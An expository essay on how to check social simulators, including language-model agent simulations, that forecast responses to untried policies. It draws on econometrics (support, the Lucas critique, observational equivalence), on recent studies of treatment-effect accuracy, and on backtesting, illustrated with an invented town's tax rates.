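# Checking what social simulators predict about policies that were never tried

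## Social simulators and the missing outcome

A social simulator is a model that takes a policy as input and predicts how a population will respond to it. The policy can be anything an authority sets, from a tax rate to the wording of an evacuation order. The prediction may be a single number, such as next year's revenue, or a picture of how thousands of people move and talk over an afternoon. Planners in transport, public health and economics have long used simulations. Researchers have recently begun to build them from large language models, which are AI systems that generate text.

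People use social simulators mostly when they have little experience to draw on. If a comparable city already charges drivers to enter its centre, a council considering such a charge can look at what happened there. If no comparable place does, the charge is an untried policy, meaning that it has never been in force in the population concerned or in one like it, so no outcome data exist. The simulator may then provide the only numerical forecast, and there is no outcome to check it against. The practical question is how much anyone can learn indirectly about the forecast's accuracy before the policy takes effect.

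### The main kinds of simulator

In a structural economic model, the modeller writes equations for what people want and what limits them, estimates the unknown quantities from data, then changes the policy in the model and solves for the new choices. *Structural Modelling in Policymaking* (Attanasio and Blair, 2018) lists the ingredients as preferences, technology, information, constraints and the rules by which people interact. *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) uses a very small model of this kind, which can describe the choice whether to go to college. Y₁ is a person's lifetime earnings with college, Y₀ is their earnings without it, and C is the cost of going. The person goes if Y₁ − Y₀ − C is above zero. After estimating how these quantities vary across the population, the modeller can forecast the effect of a tuition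 cut by lowering C for everyone and counting how many more people would go.

Such a forecast is only as reliable as its equations. Heckman defends the approach but reports that published estimates of how taxes and wages affect people's work were sometimes absurd, and that results changed with technical assumptions.

In a rule-based agent model, a programmer gives each simulated person fixed rules of behaviour, such as leaving by the nearest exit. These agents interact step by step, and the programmer totals the results to get a prediction. Researchers have used such models to study evacuations and crowds. The crowd's behaviour can surprise the programmer, but each agent only follows its rules, so an agent with no rule for a confusing announcement will never respond to one.

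Language-model agents fill that gap with generated text. A program describes a person and a situation to a language model, treats the model's answer as what that person does, and adds up the results. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates the evacuation of a university graduation ceremony this way, with 12,278 agents. Each agent has a short description, a group of companions and a view of its immediate surroundings. When something nearby changes, such as a new announcement or a threat, the language model produces a destination, a reason for choosing it and sometimes a message to the group. A conventional program with fixed rules then moves the agents through the space, and the cycle repeats. A planner can reword the announcement or block an exit and compare the casualties. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such open-ended simulations are harder to validate than older ones,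 and they present theirs as an aid to discussion rather than a tool for prediction.

The three kinds of simulator base people's responses to a new policy on different sources. A structural model uses estimated preferences, a rule-based model uses rules written by the programmer, and language-model agents use patterns learned from training text. Users of any of the three need a reason to believe that these responses would hold under conditions nobody has observed.

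### Who offers and uses them

Investors are putting money into language-model agents. The Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网 (*AI模拟赛道升温*, 2026) valued Simile, a start-up that builds agents from interviews with real people, at $2 billion in September 2026, and its rival Aaru at close to $1 billion. According to the same article, Aaru closely reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in a single day but wrongly predicted the result of the 2024 election.

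It is less clear whether any of this amounts to forecasting public policy. Simile advertises that leading companies use its product to "test policy changes", which may well mean the companies' own policies. Its partnership with the polling firm Gallup is closer to government, since it covers simulated public answers to policy questions, according to Mediafax's *Un startup din Silicon Valley vrea să înlocuiască sondajele de opinie*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Gallup has begun to compare simulated answers with those of its own survey panel. For general-population estimates, especially on questions close to the original interviews, it found the match good enough to justify continuing.

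However, people's opinions about a policy are different from its consequences. A simulation might accurately predict that a resident dislikes a tax, but this would not settle whether she would move away to avoid it.

Public officials will probably take up the new simulators slowly. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, a position paper for a workshop on policy simulation, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) expect policymaking to lag well behind other uses of AI, partly because voters can punish politicians who relied on a faulty simulation. Only five emergency-preparedness professionals took part in the trial of WhatIf, using it to compare options and find gaps in their plans for three disaster scenarios. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* warns that when budgets are tight, simulated consultation could crowd out real consultation, which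 is slower.

### A town and its tax rates

An invented town has tried three rates of a local tax. The tax base is the total value the rate applies to, and revenue is the rate times the base.

| Tax rate | Tax base | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100 | 20 |
| 25% | 95 | 23.75 |
| 30% | 90 | 27 |

Each rise of five percentage points in the tax rate shrank the tax base by five. Residents may have worked less, left or found exemptions, but the figures do not distinguish between these causes. Revenue still rose, and the council now wants to know how much a 60% rate would raise.

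A 60% rate on a base of 45 would raise 27, the same as the present revenue, so the new rate would raise more only if the base stayed above 45. The council therefore needs to know whether doubling the rate would halve the base, but its records stop at a base of 90.

The council could test the single rate of 60% in a simulator, or it could use an optimizer, which is any procedure that searches a simulator for the policy with the highest predicted value. The optimizer proposes a rate, say 35%, and the simulator predicts the revenue. The optimizer compares this prediction with earlier ones and proposes another rate, perhaps 45%, repeating the process until no further change raises the prediction. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar search in which simulated workers also adapt to each new tax schedule. A real town might change its tax once a year, while a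 fast simulator can test thousands of rates in an afternoon. But the search relies entirely on the simulator's predictions, and nobody checks them against the town at any step.

### Treatment effects and support

The council wants the simulator to estimate a treatment effect, the difference between the outcome under a policy and the outcome the same population would have had without it. For one person, economists write this as Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the outcome with the policy and Y₀ the outcome without it. Nobody observes both. In the college example, where the "policy" is college, we can't observe what a graduate would have earned had she not gone. Researchers therefore estimate averages instead, such as the average treatment effect E(Y₁ − Y₀), which is the mean difference over a whole population. They do this by comparing people who received the policy with similar people who did not.

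The town has no such comparison group, because everyone in it faces the same rate. When the rate rose from 25% to 30%, revenue rose by 3.25. That increase is the treatment effect only if revenue would otherwise have stayed at 23.75, so a new factory opening in the same year would make the comparison invalid. For simplicity, suppose that nothing else changed and that each revenue figure is exactly what its rate produced. Even then, the problem with 60% remains.

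A rate of 60% is outside the data's support, the range of policies and conditions that the data cover. The town's data cover only three rates, ranging from 20% to 30%, so 60% is 30 percentage points above the top of a range that is only 10 points wide.

The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil, in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, state a version of the requirement in symbols, for estimating the effect of a policy already in place:

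0 < Pr(D = 1 | X) < 1

Here D = 1 means that a person received the policy, and X stands for characteristics such as age or income. The condition requires that among people of every relevant kind, some received the policy and some did not. For an untried policy, the probability of having received it is zero for everyone, so the data contain only outcomes without the policy (Y₀) and none with it (Y₁).

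The characteristics of the people affected, X, also matter. If only homeowners have ever faced a certain charge, the data include no tenants who faced it, so applying the charge to tenants is outside the support.

### Three tasks for policy analysis

Heckman and Vytlacil distinguish three jobs that economists do: working out what a past policy did, applying that result to a new setting, and predicting what a policy that nobody has experienced would do. For the town, the first job is to work out how the rise from 25% to 30% affected revenue. The second is to predict what 30% would do in a neighbouring town, where more residents could easily move across the boundary. The third is to predict what 60% would do.

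Each job needs stronger assumptions than the last. Evaluating the past rise requires a credible account of what would have happened without it. Applying the result to the neighbours also requires a reason to think that they respond in the same way, or a model of how they differ. Predicting the effect of 60% requires invariance, which means that some relation in people's behaviour stays the same when the policy changes. The analyst can then estimate that relation under the old rates and apply it under the new one.

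Heckman observes that economic policy analysts face the third job daily. He says structural models address it but "program evaluation", the tradition that measures effects through experiments and close substitutes for them, does not. In the lecture slides *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) allows one exception, a demonstration programme that puts the policy into force. But once a policy has had a demonstration, it is no longer wholly untried, and a demonstration is not always possible. Attanasio and Blair point out that some proposals have no precedent and no feasible trial, and that sometimes there are too many options to try each one.

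Heckman has a side in this dispute, and "address" does not mean "predict correctly." A structural model will return a revenue figure for 60%, but whether the figure is right depends on whether the invariance holds. Producing a figure is no evidence that it does. Heckman and Vytlacil show that experimental methods, when used to forecast new policies, need assumptions very like those of the structural models they were meant to improve on.

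### How far a policy departs from experience

Untried policies differ in how unfamiliar they are. The mildest departure is a new value of a familiar instrument. The town's 60% is an example, and so is 31%, though hardly anyone would worry about 31%. Among policies of this kind, how much to worry about a prediction depends mostly on how far the new value is from the data.

A new combination of familiar instruments can also lie outside the support of the data, even if each instrument lies inside it. Suppose one town has raised its tax, another has introduced a childcare subsidy, and a third plans to do both. The data cover each measure alone, so they do not show whether the subsidy would weaken the response to the tax, for instance by keeping parents in work who would otherwise have quit.

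The effects of a new policy instrument are sometimes the hardest to predict, but Heckman and Vytlacil describe a way to do it for some instruments by translating them into something people have already experienced. Their main example, which goes back to the economist Jacob Marschak in 1953, is a wage tax in a country that has never had one. People there have responded to different wages, and the tax changes the wage they take home. With a tax rate τ, a worker whose wage is z keeps (1 − τ)z. Under a 25% tax, someone who earns $20 an hour keeps $15, so the analyst forecasts that worker's choice from the choices of similar people who earned $15 with no tax.

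This works only if two conditions hold. First, take-home wages under the tax must fall within the range of wages already on record, or the analyst is extrapolating again. Second, people must respond to $15 after tax just as they would to a plain wage of $15. The second condition becomes less plausible as the tax rate rises. At 60%, a worker on $30 an hour keeps $12 and pays $18 in tax, which is a good reason to look for cash jobs or move to another town. Someone whose job simply pays $12 has no such tax to avoid, so data on low wages don't show how workers would respond to that incentive.

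The same method works for a first-ever tuition fee, if the analyst can assume that a thousand dollars in fees discourages students exactly as much as a thousand dollars less in later earnings. Environmental economists use it to predict the effect of a park entrance fee from what visitors already spend on travel. Heckman and Vytlacil call the method standard but sometimes controversial. They call the forecasting problem intractable when a policy has components that analysts cannot relate to anything whose effects they can already identify.

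A policy's novelty is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how hard its effects are to forecast. A forecast for a country's first wage tax, at a low rate, may rest on better evidence than one for the town's 60% rate, even though the town has taxed its residents for years. It is more useful to ask what the forecast assumes people will treat as equivalent to the new policy, and whether the data cover that equivalent.

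### Why there is no test set

Machine-learning developers ordinarily check a predictive model by holding back part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and scoring its predictions against the held-back answers. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes a competition that applies this method to simulated people. Entrants try to represent hard-to-reach populations, and the organisers evaluate them on unreleased survey data from the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Bank, covering about 40,000 respondents in 14 countries. The design is sound, and it is possible because real people answered the surveys.

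An untried policy has no outcome to check a prediction against. This is central to Luo and colleagues' doubts about validity, because prediction accuracy, the standard measure in machine learning, does not apply to events that never happen. They add that the known workarounds for partly missing outcomes do not help. Those workarounds suit cases like bank lending, where a bank learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. If some loan officers are more lenient than others, the extra borrowers they accept give some evidence of how applicants rejected by stricter officers would have behaved. The town offers no such evidence, because no household has ever paid 60%.

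The argument is correct that a forecast about an untried policy cannot be scored directly. It does not show that no other evidence can bear on the forecast, and Luo and colleagues call for new ways of interrogating simulations. They propose institutional limits that would bar developers and officials from treating simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulating populations without their participation, and using simulations for which nobody is accountable. As part of accountability, they ask that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. They also raise a problem that affects policies that have been tried. Where past policy was discriminatory, the records of how people behaved under it are a product of that discrimination, so even a real outcome may be a poor standard for judging a simulation.

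The council could run a held-out test on its existing records. It could fit a simulator to the years at 20% and 30%, then use it to predict revenue for the year at 25%. A straight line between the two tax bases gives a base of 95 and revenue of 23.75, which is exactly right. However, this tests the simulator only at 25%. Thousands of household records from the same years would make the test more precise, but they would not check predictions at 60%, where two simulators that match every figure in the town's records can still disagree.

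## Why reproducing the past does not validate a counterfactual

Two short formulas show how that can happen. Write t for the tax rate, so that a 20% rate is 0.2. Simulator A predicts a tax base of

120 − 100t

and simulator B predicts a tax base of

120 − 100t − 1000(t − 0.2)(t − 0.25)(t − 0.3)

At every rate the town has tried, one of B's three brackets equals zero, so the extra term vanishes and both simulators give bases of exactly 100, 95 and 90. Above 30%, none of the brackets is zero, and the term grows quickly.

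| Tax rate | Base in A | Revenue in A | Base in B | Revenue in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90 | 27 | 90 | 27 |
| 35% | 85 | 29.75 | 84.25 | 29.49 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 | 77 | 30.80 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 | 55 | 27.50 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 18 | 10.80 |

A predicts that a 60% rate would raise a third more revenue than the council collects now, whereas B predicts that revenue would fall by 60%. Revenue in A peaks at a 60% rate, so an optimizer searching A would recommend that rate.

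The 1000 in B is arbitrary. With any other number k in its place, the simulator still matches all three observations, but its revenue prediction for 60% becomes 36 − 0.0252k. A modeller could therefore choose k to produce whatever figure the council wanted.

Between 20% and 30%, the two predicted bases differ by less than 0.05, which ordinary year-to-year noise would hide. A year at 35% could distinguish A from B if the records were precise enough. But even if the base came out at 85, as A predicts, a modeller could multiply B's extra term by (t − 0.35) to get a new rival that matches all four observations and still disagrees with A at 60%.

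Economists call two models observationally equivalent when they imply the same data under every condition anyone has observed. People who build agent models call the same problem equifinality, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) conclude in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that reproducing a pattern shows that a mechanism could have produced it, but doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

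Simplicity is a sensible reason to prefer A for a forecast at 31%, where the choice hardly matters because the two simulators practically agree. At 60% it would be the only reason to prefer A, and it is a weak one because people don't necessarily respond to taxes in straight lines. Both formulas also fail at higher rates. A leaves a base of 20 under a tax of 100%, when nobody keeps any of what the rate applies to. B's base turns negative at a rate just below 64%, so its modeller would have to stop it at zero. Theory can rule out absurd predictions at the extremes, but it doesn't rule out a base of either 60 or 18 at a rate of 60%.

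### The Lucas critique

The comparison of A and B assumes that the town has one fixed response curve and that the council has seen a small part of it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such a curve can itself move when policy changes. He was criticizing the large statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy.

1. The equations in such a model summarise people's decision rules, such as how much firms invest at a given interest rate.
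2. People choose those rules to suit their circumstances, including how they expect the government to behave.
3. A change in policy changes what people have reason to expect.
4. A change in policy therefore changes the decision rules, and the old equations stop describing them.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. Past data in several countries showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once a government runs high inflation on purpose, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

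*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) reproduces Lucas's notation, in which the parameters of behaviour are a function, θ(λ), of the parameters of policy, λ. A new policy therefore affects the economy both by changing the policy variables and by changing θ. A modeller who estimates θ under the old policy and holds it fixed captures only the first effect.

In simulator A, the behavioural parameter is the 100, which means that each extra percentage point of tax shrinks the base by one. Residents responded that way when the council raised the rate in steps of five points. If the council doubles the tax instead, residents may come to expect further large increases. A shopkeeper who could live with 60% for one year might leave because she now expects 70% the year after. The same 60% rate could therefore produce different bases, depending on whether residents think it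 is temporary, and no formula containing only t can represent that difference.

How much this matters depends on whether people notice the change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes a method for choosing the path of a policy instrument, such as an interest rate, from measured responses to past policy surprises. The paper accepts Lucas's argument as a limit on the method, because forward-looking people would notice a run of surprises that all served one plan and would adjust. It defends the method for small surprises over short periods, when the public might take a long time to notice the change. By that standard, a rise to 31% is probably small enough, but everyone in the town would notice a rise to 60%.

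According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), responses measured under one set of rules do carry over to another if policy affects private behaviour only through the path that people expect the instrument to take. For this to hold in the town, residents would have to respond only to the rates they expect to pay and to nothing else the council does. A council could debate whether that is true, but the town's revenue records can't settle it, since the town has never changed its rules in this way.

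Changing expectations are only one source of instability. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) extends the concern to any statistical model of economic life, whose parameters may shift because of a financial crisis, a new technology, a cultural change, or a policy that alters how households save and how workers decide on effort. The town's old response would stop applying if a 60% rate made tax avoidance a normal topic of conversation, even if residents were not shrewd forecasters.

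### Building on what stays the same

The usual reply to Lucas is to look for something more basic than the response curve that stays the same when policy changes. Preferences and constraints may do so, even though the behaviour they produce changes.

A simple model of the town gives each household a breaking point, the tax rate above which it would rather leave. Breaking points depend on income, work and attachment to the place, and by assumption they don't depend on the current rate. The tax base at a given tax rate is the total taxable value of the households whose breaking points are at or above that rate.

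This model assumes invariance, but that is not enough to answer the council's question. The records show that households accounting for 5 of the base had breaking points between 20% and 25%, and households accounting for another 5 had them between 25% and 30%. The households accounting for the other 90 stayed, so the records show only that their breaking points are above 30%. If households accounting for 30 of that 90 have breaking points between 30% and 60%, the base at 60% is 60, as in A. If the figure is 72 instead of 30, the base is 18, as in B. Both simulators are therefore compatible with preferences that never change.

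So the reply requires both invariance and data that reveal the relevant part of people's preferences. Where the data don't reveal that part, structural modellers often assume a shape for it. For example, they might assume that breaking points follow a bell curve and use the 10 units that left to help locate it. The forecast for 60% then depends heavily on the assumed shape. Evidence from elsewhere is better where it exists. If households in the region have faced rent increases as large as the extra tax, their moves are evidence about breaking points above 30%, provided that people respond to rent and tax in the same way.

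However, Marschak, whose wage-tax example appeared earlier, observed that many policy questions require only certain combinations of a model's parameters, and that these are often easier to estimate than the individual parameters. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim. To predict revenue at a 60% rate, the council needs only the total tax base at that rate. It doesn't need to know how much of the loss comes from people leaving and how much from people working less, though it would if it were planning school places. To find out whether 60% would raise more than the present rate, it needs to know only whether the base would stay above 45. For a rate of 27%, it can interpolate between its own observations without a theory of households.

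Following the maxim avoids much unnecessary modelling, but answering the 60% question still requires some relation that holds at 60%. A and B fall on opposite sides of 45.

Invariance also remains an assumption, even for preferences. A household's attachment to the town may depend on how many of its friends still live there. A more awkward objection concerns governments. According to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the strategy Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent recommended is open to Lucas's own critique. For example, if residents are as forward-looking as the theory supposes, they already gave some weight to the chance of a large tax rise when they chose how to behave at 30%. An analyst who treats the rise as a complete surprise then misdescribes their behaviour at both rates.

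*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) claims that language-model agents are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulations and economic theory, because they can reason about a changed environment while conventional agents follow fixed rules. A simulated resident who reads about a 60% tax will probably answer differently from one who reads about a 30% tax. But Lucas's objection was about whether a model's response to a new policy matches the real one, and flexibility doesn't guarantee that match. The modeller still needs an invariance assumption, which is now that the language model turns circumstances into behaviour as people do, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

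*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) describes an epidemic model that uses a language model to generate behaviour for representative types of people. The epidemic model forecast infections and unemployment with less error than the alternatives the researchers tried. They then took the version calibrated to the Delta wave of COVID-19 and asked what would have happened if the Omicron variant had arrived earlier, changing how easily the virus spreads but not how people behave. This is a legitimate way to isolate the effect of the virus. But the result is a correct forecast of an early Omicron wave only if people would have reacted to Omicron as they did to Delta, and the lower forecast error under Delta is no evidence that they would have.

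### Plausible mechanisms

If matching outputs is not enough to validate a simulator, perhaps validation should rest on how the simulator produces them, as Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. They define a mechanism as the set of parts and activities that actually produces an outcome, and they sort simulations into four levels by what the modeller has supplied. The lowest level is a sandbox with no stated target. The second is a "phenomenal" model, which reproduces a defined pattern by any means. At the third level, the modeller states which components of the simulation correspond to which real causes, and at the fourth, the modeller also provides evidence for those correspondences.

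Zhao and colleagues hold that a phenomenal model can't be used to test counterfactual scenarios because it lacks the relevant causal structure. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, although most people don't multiply that way. The sticks give the right products, but they would be useless for predicting how well a class of children would multiply if given half the time.

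"Can't" is a little too strong, because Simulator A has no mechanism and its forecast for 31% is probably fine. Zhao and colleagues accept purely predictive models where someone can check them against outcomes. Their argument is strongest for policies far from the data, where we have no reason to believe a forecast unless we have reason to trust what produced it.

Stating a mechanism doesn't settle the matter either. Anyone can attach the breaking-point explanation to A or B, and a survey of moving costs might lend some support to each. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a simulation has completely captured the real mechanism, that a successful test can't be credited to one particular component, and that their scale doesn't define how much plausibility is enough.

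A stated mechanism does give the council more to check. If households leave when they reach a breaking point, those who left at 30% should mostly be people who could move easily, such as tenants with jobs outside the town. If the base shrank because owners found exemptions, the same people should still be living there. The council can't tell which explanation is right from total revenue, but it can from a list of who left. This kind of evidence reduces the number of simulators worth considering, even though it comes from 30% and not from 60%.

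Checking the parts one at a time may also miss interactions that nobody has observed. Suppose the council has good evidence on how households respond to tax, which A describes correctly, and good evidence that shops survive until the base falls below 70. At a 60% tax, the direct response takes the base to 60, the shops close, and some households that would have tolerated the tax leave because they have nowhere to buy food. If their departure lowers the base by another 20, it ends at 40 and revenue at 24, which is less than the town collects now. Each component passed its test, but nobody had seen them interact because the town's base had never fallen below 90.

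The same gap is common in simulations with language-model agents. Zhao and colleagues find that researchers often show that an individual agent works, for example that it remembers facts, and then treat this as evidence that the whole simulated society behaves realistically. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, add that collective outcomes often depend less on what people tell each other than on institutions, such as voting rules, prices, enforcement and the ranking of posts on a platform. If a simulation has no working model of tax inspection, a researcher can study more frequent audits only by mentioning them in the agents' instructions. The agents may then talk convincingly about audits, but the simulation has no way to catch those who cheat, and how many stop cheating will depend on the wording of the instructions.

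### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Many researchers have judged their simulations by how believable they look. Larooij and Törnberg searched for studies up to March 2025 in which several language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Of the 35 they found, they counted 15 that relied solely on subjective assessments and 22 that used such assessments as their main form of validation. Zhao and colleagues describe these 22 as relying on "believability", but the original category is somewhat wider. It includes ratings by experts, paid online workers and other language models, as well as loose comparisons with familiar social patterns.

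Although the review had a single coder and the field has moved on since, it found weaknesses in early practice. Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, although language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Roughly half made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but several of those tested surface features, such as writing style, that the simulation was not meant to explain.

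A more careful researcher measures statistical realism, which is how closely simulated answers resemble real people's answers to the same questions. But forecasting a policy's effect means predicting the difference between people's responses with and without the policy, and a simulator can produce realistic answers while getting that difference wrong.

Suppose support for a measure is 50 points out of 100, and rises to 55 after people read a message about it, so the message has an effect of 5 points. One simulator predicts 60 and 65. Both predictions are 10 points too high, but the estimated effect is exactly right. A second simulator predicts 50 and 65. Anyone choosing on realism would pick this one, because its predictions are off by only 5 points on average, but it estimates the effect at 15 points, three times the true value.

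*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether this happens in practice. It uses an international experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries each received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Participants were assigned at random, so the experiment provides real treatment effects to test against. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and an action, the number of trees participants got planted by completing a task. All three were measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

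Li and Ji gave three language models a profile of each participant, with details such as age, country, education, household goods and political orientation. If a participant had received an intervention, the prompt also included the text of that intervention. The models predicted each person's answers. For comparison, Li and Ji applied two standard regression methods to the same outcomes and background variables.

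| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual responses | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The language models predicted individual responses almost as well as the regressions did, but their error on treatment effects was about double that of the regressions. A developer who checked only individual responses would have had no warning of this. The regressions learned from real participants' answers, so the result doesn't mean that a council could use a regression to forecast an untried policy.

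Li and Ji also imitated a developer choosing a prompt before any effects are known. They compared several ways of prompting on 5,093 participants from the control group, who had received no intervention, and selected two for further testing. One showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and the same arm of the experiment. It gave the most realistic responses with all three language models, but it made the treatment-effect estimates worse in 8 of the 9 combinations of language model and outcome. For the tree-planting action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

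The other prompt asked the model to work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting the answer. Its effect on realism was mixed, but it improved the treatment-effect estimates in 8 of 9 cases. A developer who judged prompts by realism would have chosen the harmful prompt and might well have discarded this one.

Realism was also a poor guide to which countries' estimates could be trusted. Across countries, its rank correlation with treatment-effect accuracy was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Two more experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries and 20,785 people, also showed no consistent relation.

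The simulations did worst on actions, which are what public policy usually aims to change. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with planting trees, at 0.11. Among participants simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes. Yet the prompt that distorted this correlation most also gave the best effect estimates overall, so even matching the real correlation would have been a poor basis for choosing a prompt. Telling the model that attitudes and actions are only loosely connected improved predictions for some interventions and worsened them for others.

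These numbers may not carry over to newer systems. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small when released and are now old. Li and Ji did no further training on human data, and all their experiments concerned climate. A current large model might do much better on both measures. Its developer would still have to measure treatment effects, because realistic answers do not mathematically guarantee accurate effects for any model.

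### When the treatment changes the person

In Li and Ji's simulated experiments, the researcher describes the same person twice, adds the intervention to one description, and compares the answers. The design resembles a randomised trial, but Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the comparison often doesn't isolate the intervention's effect, because adding the intervention can also change what kind of person the model simulates.

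In one example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to a health-coaching program. One version of the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and another speaks in general terms. The model gets only a short description of the man, so it fills in the rest from all the text it is given, including how the coach talks. It may make him a serious athlete when the coach is technical and someone who rarely exercises when the coach is not. If he reports being happier with the second coach, that may be because the coach is better or because the model made him easier to please.

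Let L be the traits that the prompt specifies, X the person's full set of traits, A the treatment and Y the response. In a randomised trial, chance assigns the treatment, so traits in both groups follow the distribution P(X | L). In the simulation, the model fills in the missing traits from a prompt that includes the treatment, so the distribution is P(X | A, L), which can differ between the groups. If it does, the measured difference in Y mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the groups' different traits. Lin and colleagues trace this to the training data, where people with different traits end up in different situations, often by choice.

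The town example shows how large the error could be. Suppose half the residents are committed to the town and have a 10% chance of leaving under a 60% tax, while the rest have a 70% chance. Overall, 40% would leave. Now suppose that in the model's training text, most people living under very high taxes are those who chose to stay. Mentioning a 60% rate might then lead the model to portray 80% of residents as committed. Only 22% of the simulated residents would leave, even if the model used the correct probability for each group.

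To detect such shifts, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people control questions about things the treatment could not have changed, such as race and citizenship. In one set of tests, the person read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In others, the person discussed a book or film with an AI assistant instructed to praise or criticize it. For most models, they simulated 100 people with 30 trials each. Answers to the control questions often differed between the two conditions, though the size of the difference varied considerably between models.

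Larger models may not fix the problem, because capable models are good at filling in a coherent person from scattered clues. In the film test, two of the smaller, older models showed very little drift, but one of those two showed the most drift in the political survey.

Adding detail to the description of a simulated person can reduce the drift, because it leaves less for the model to fill in. Lin and colleagues asked simulated people for more of their traits, fixed the answers in both conditions and repeated the experiment. Fixing answers closely related to the treatment and the outcome usually reduced the drift. Fixing general facts such as region, income, education and marital status increased it at first in several models, which is a concern for simulations that describe their agents mainly by demographics. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

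A settled estimate may still be wrong. Lin and colleagues did not compare the simulated effects with real ones, so their test can detect a contaminated comparison but can't show that a clean one is accurate. Control questions are also hard to choose. The treatment shouldn't affect race, but race may be unrelated to the traits that drift, while answers to a question closer to the subject may reflect a genuine effect of the treatment.

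This finding conflicts with a common argument for simulated experiments. In *From Plausible to Causal*, Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026) point out that communities on real platforms often adopt stricter rules because they already have more abuse, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. They conclude that a simulation removes this difficulty by design, because the researcher decides when a rule applies. They are right that nothing in the simulated community influences that decision, but the comparison also requires the people to be the same with and without the rule. Lin and colleagues give good reason to doubt that language-model agents meet this requirement.

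Goyal and colleagues call the results of such experiments "simulator-conditional", meaning that they hold inside the simulator and apply outside it only as far as the simulator is faithful. In their invented example, 30% of online discussions turn into severe harassment without an automated calming reply, and 8% do with one. They propose that a simulator is good enough when both percentages are close to the real ones. A researcher can check both percentages if the policy is already in use somewhere, but if it has never been tried, they can check only the percentage without it.

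## Backtesting on past policy changes

An untried policy has no outcome to compare with a prediction, but most authorities have changed their rules before, and researchers can test a simulator on those changes. In a backtest, they give the simulator only information from before a past change and score its predictions against what followed. The town could run a backtest on its rise from 25% to 30%.

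1. The council chooses the change and the outcome to predict, here the revenue in each quarter of the two years after the rise. It does so before anyone runs the simulator, so that nobody can quietly drop the changes that the simulator gets wrong.
2. It freezes the information date. The simulator may use whatever people knew on the day before the council announced the rise, and nothing later. The announcement matters more than the starting date, because residents may have reacted as soon as they heard.
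3. The modeller fixes the simulator, including its equations or prompts, the version of any language model and the number of runs.
4. The modeller enters the 30% rate and records the predictions.
5. The council compares the predictions with its records and with simple baselines, which are forecasts that need no simulator.

The direction of a change is the easiest thing to predict. The council decides in advance how small a movement counts as no change, say 2% either way, then checks whether the simulator correctly predicted a rise, a fall or no change. The size and timing of a change are harder to predict. People take months to sell a house or change jobs, so revenue might jump in the first quarter and fall back over the next year. A simulator could therefore predict the second year accurately even if it was badly wrong about the first.

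The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Revenue after the rise was 27.

| Baseline forecast | Revenue | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue stays the same | 23.75 | 3.25 |
| Tax base stays the same | 28.50 | 1.50 |
| Tax base falls by 5, as it did last time | 27.00 | 0 |

A simulator that predicted 26.5 would get the direction right and be much more accurate than a forecast of "no change", but it would be less accurate than extending the earlier trend, which anyone could do on paper. Real records are messier than this example, but a continued trend is often hard to beat.

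### Fitted, observed and caused

Modellers calibrate a simulator by adjusting its unknown quantities until its output matches some data. If they calibrate it to the two years after the tax rise and then compare it with those same two years, a good match shows only that the adjustment worked. A backtest is stricter because it compares the simulator with data that weren't used to build it. For example, a modeller who knew only the bases at 20% and 25% might have written 120 − 100t − 1000(t − 0.2)(t − 0.25), which fits both. This formula predicts a base of 85 at 30%, but the true figure is 90, so a backtest at that rate would have revealed the error. Simulator B matches the true figure because its third bracket contains the 0.3, which its author added after seeing the base at that rate.

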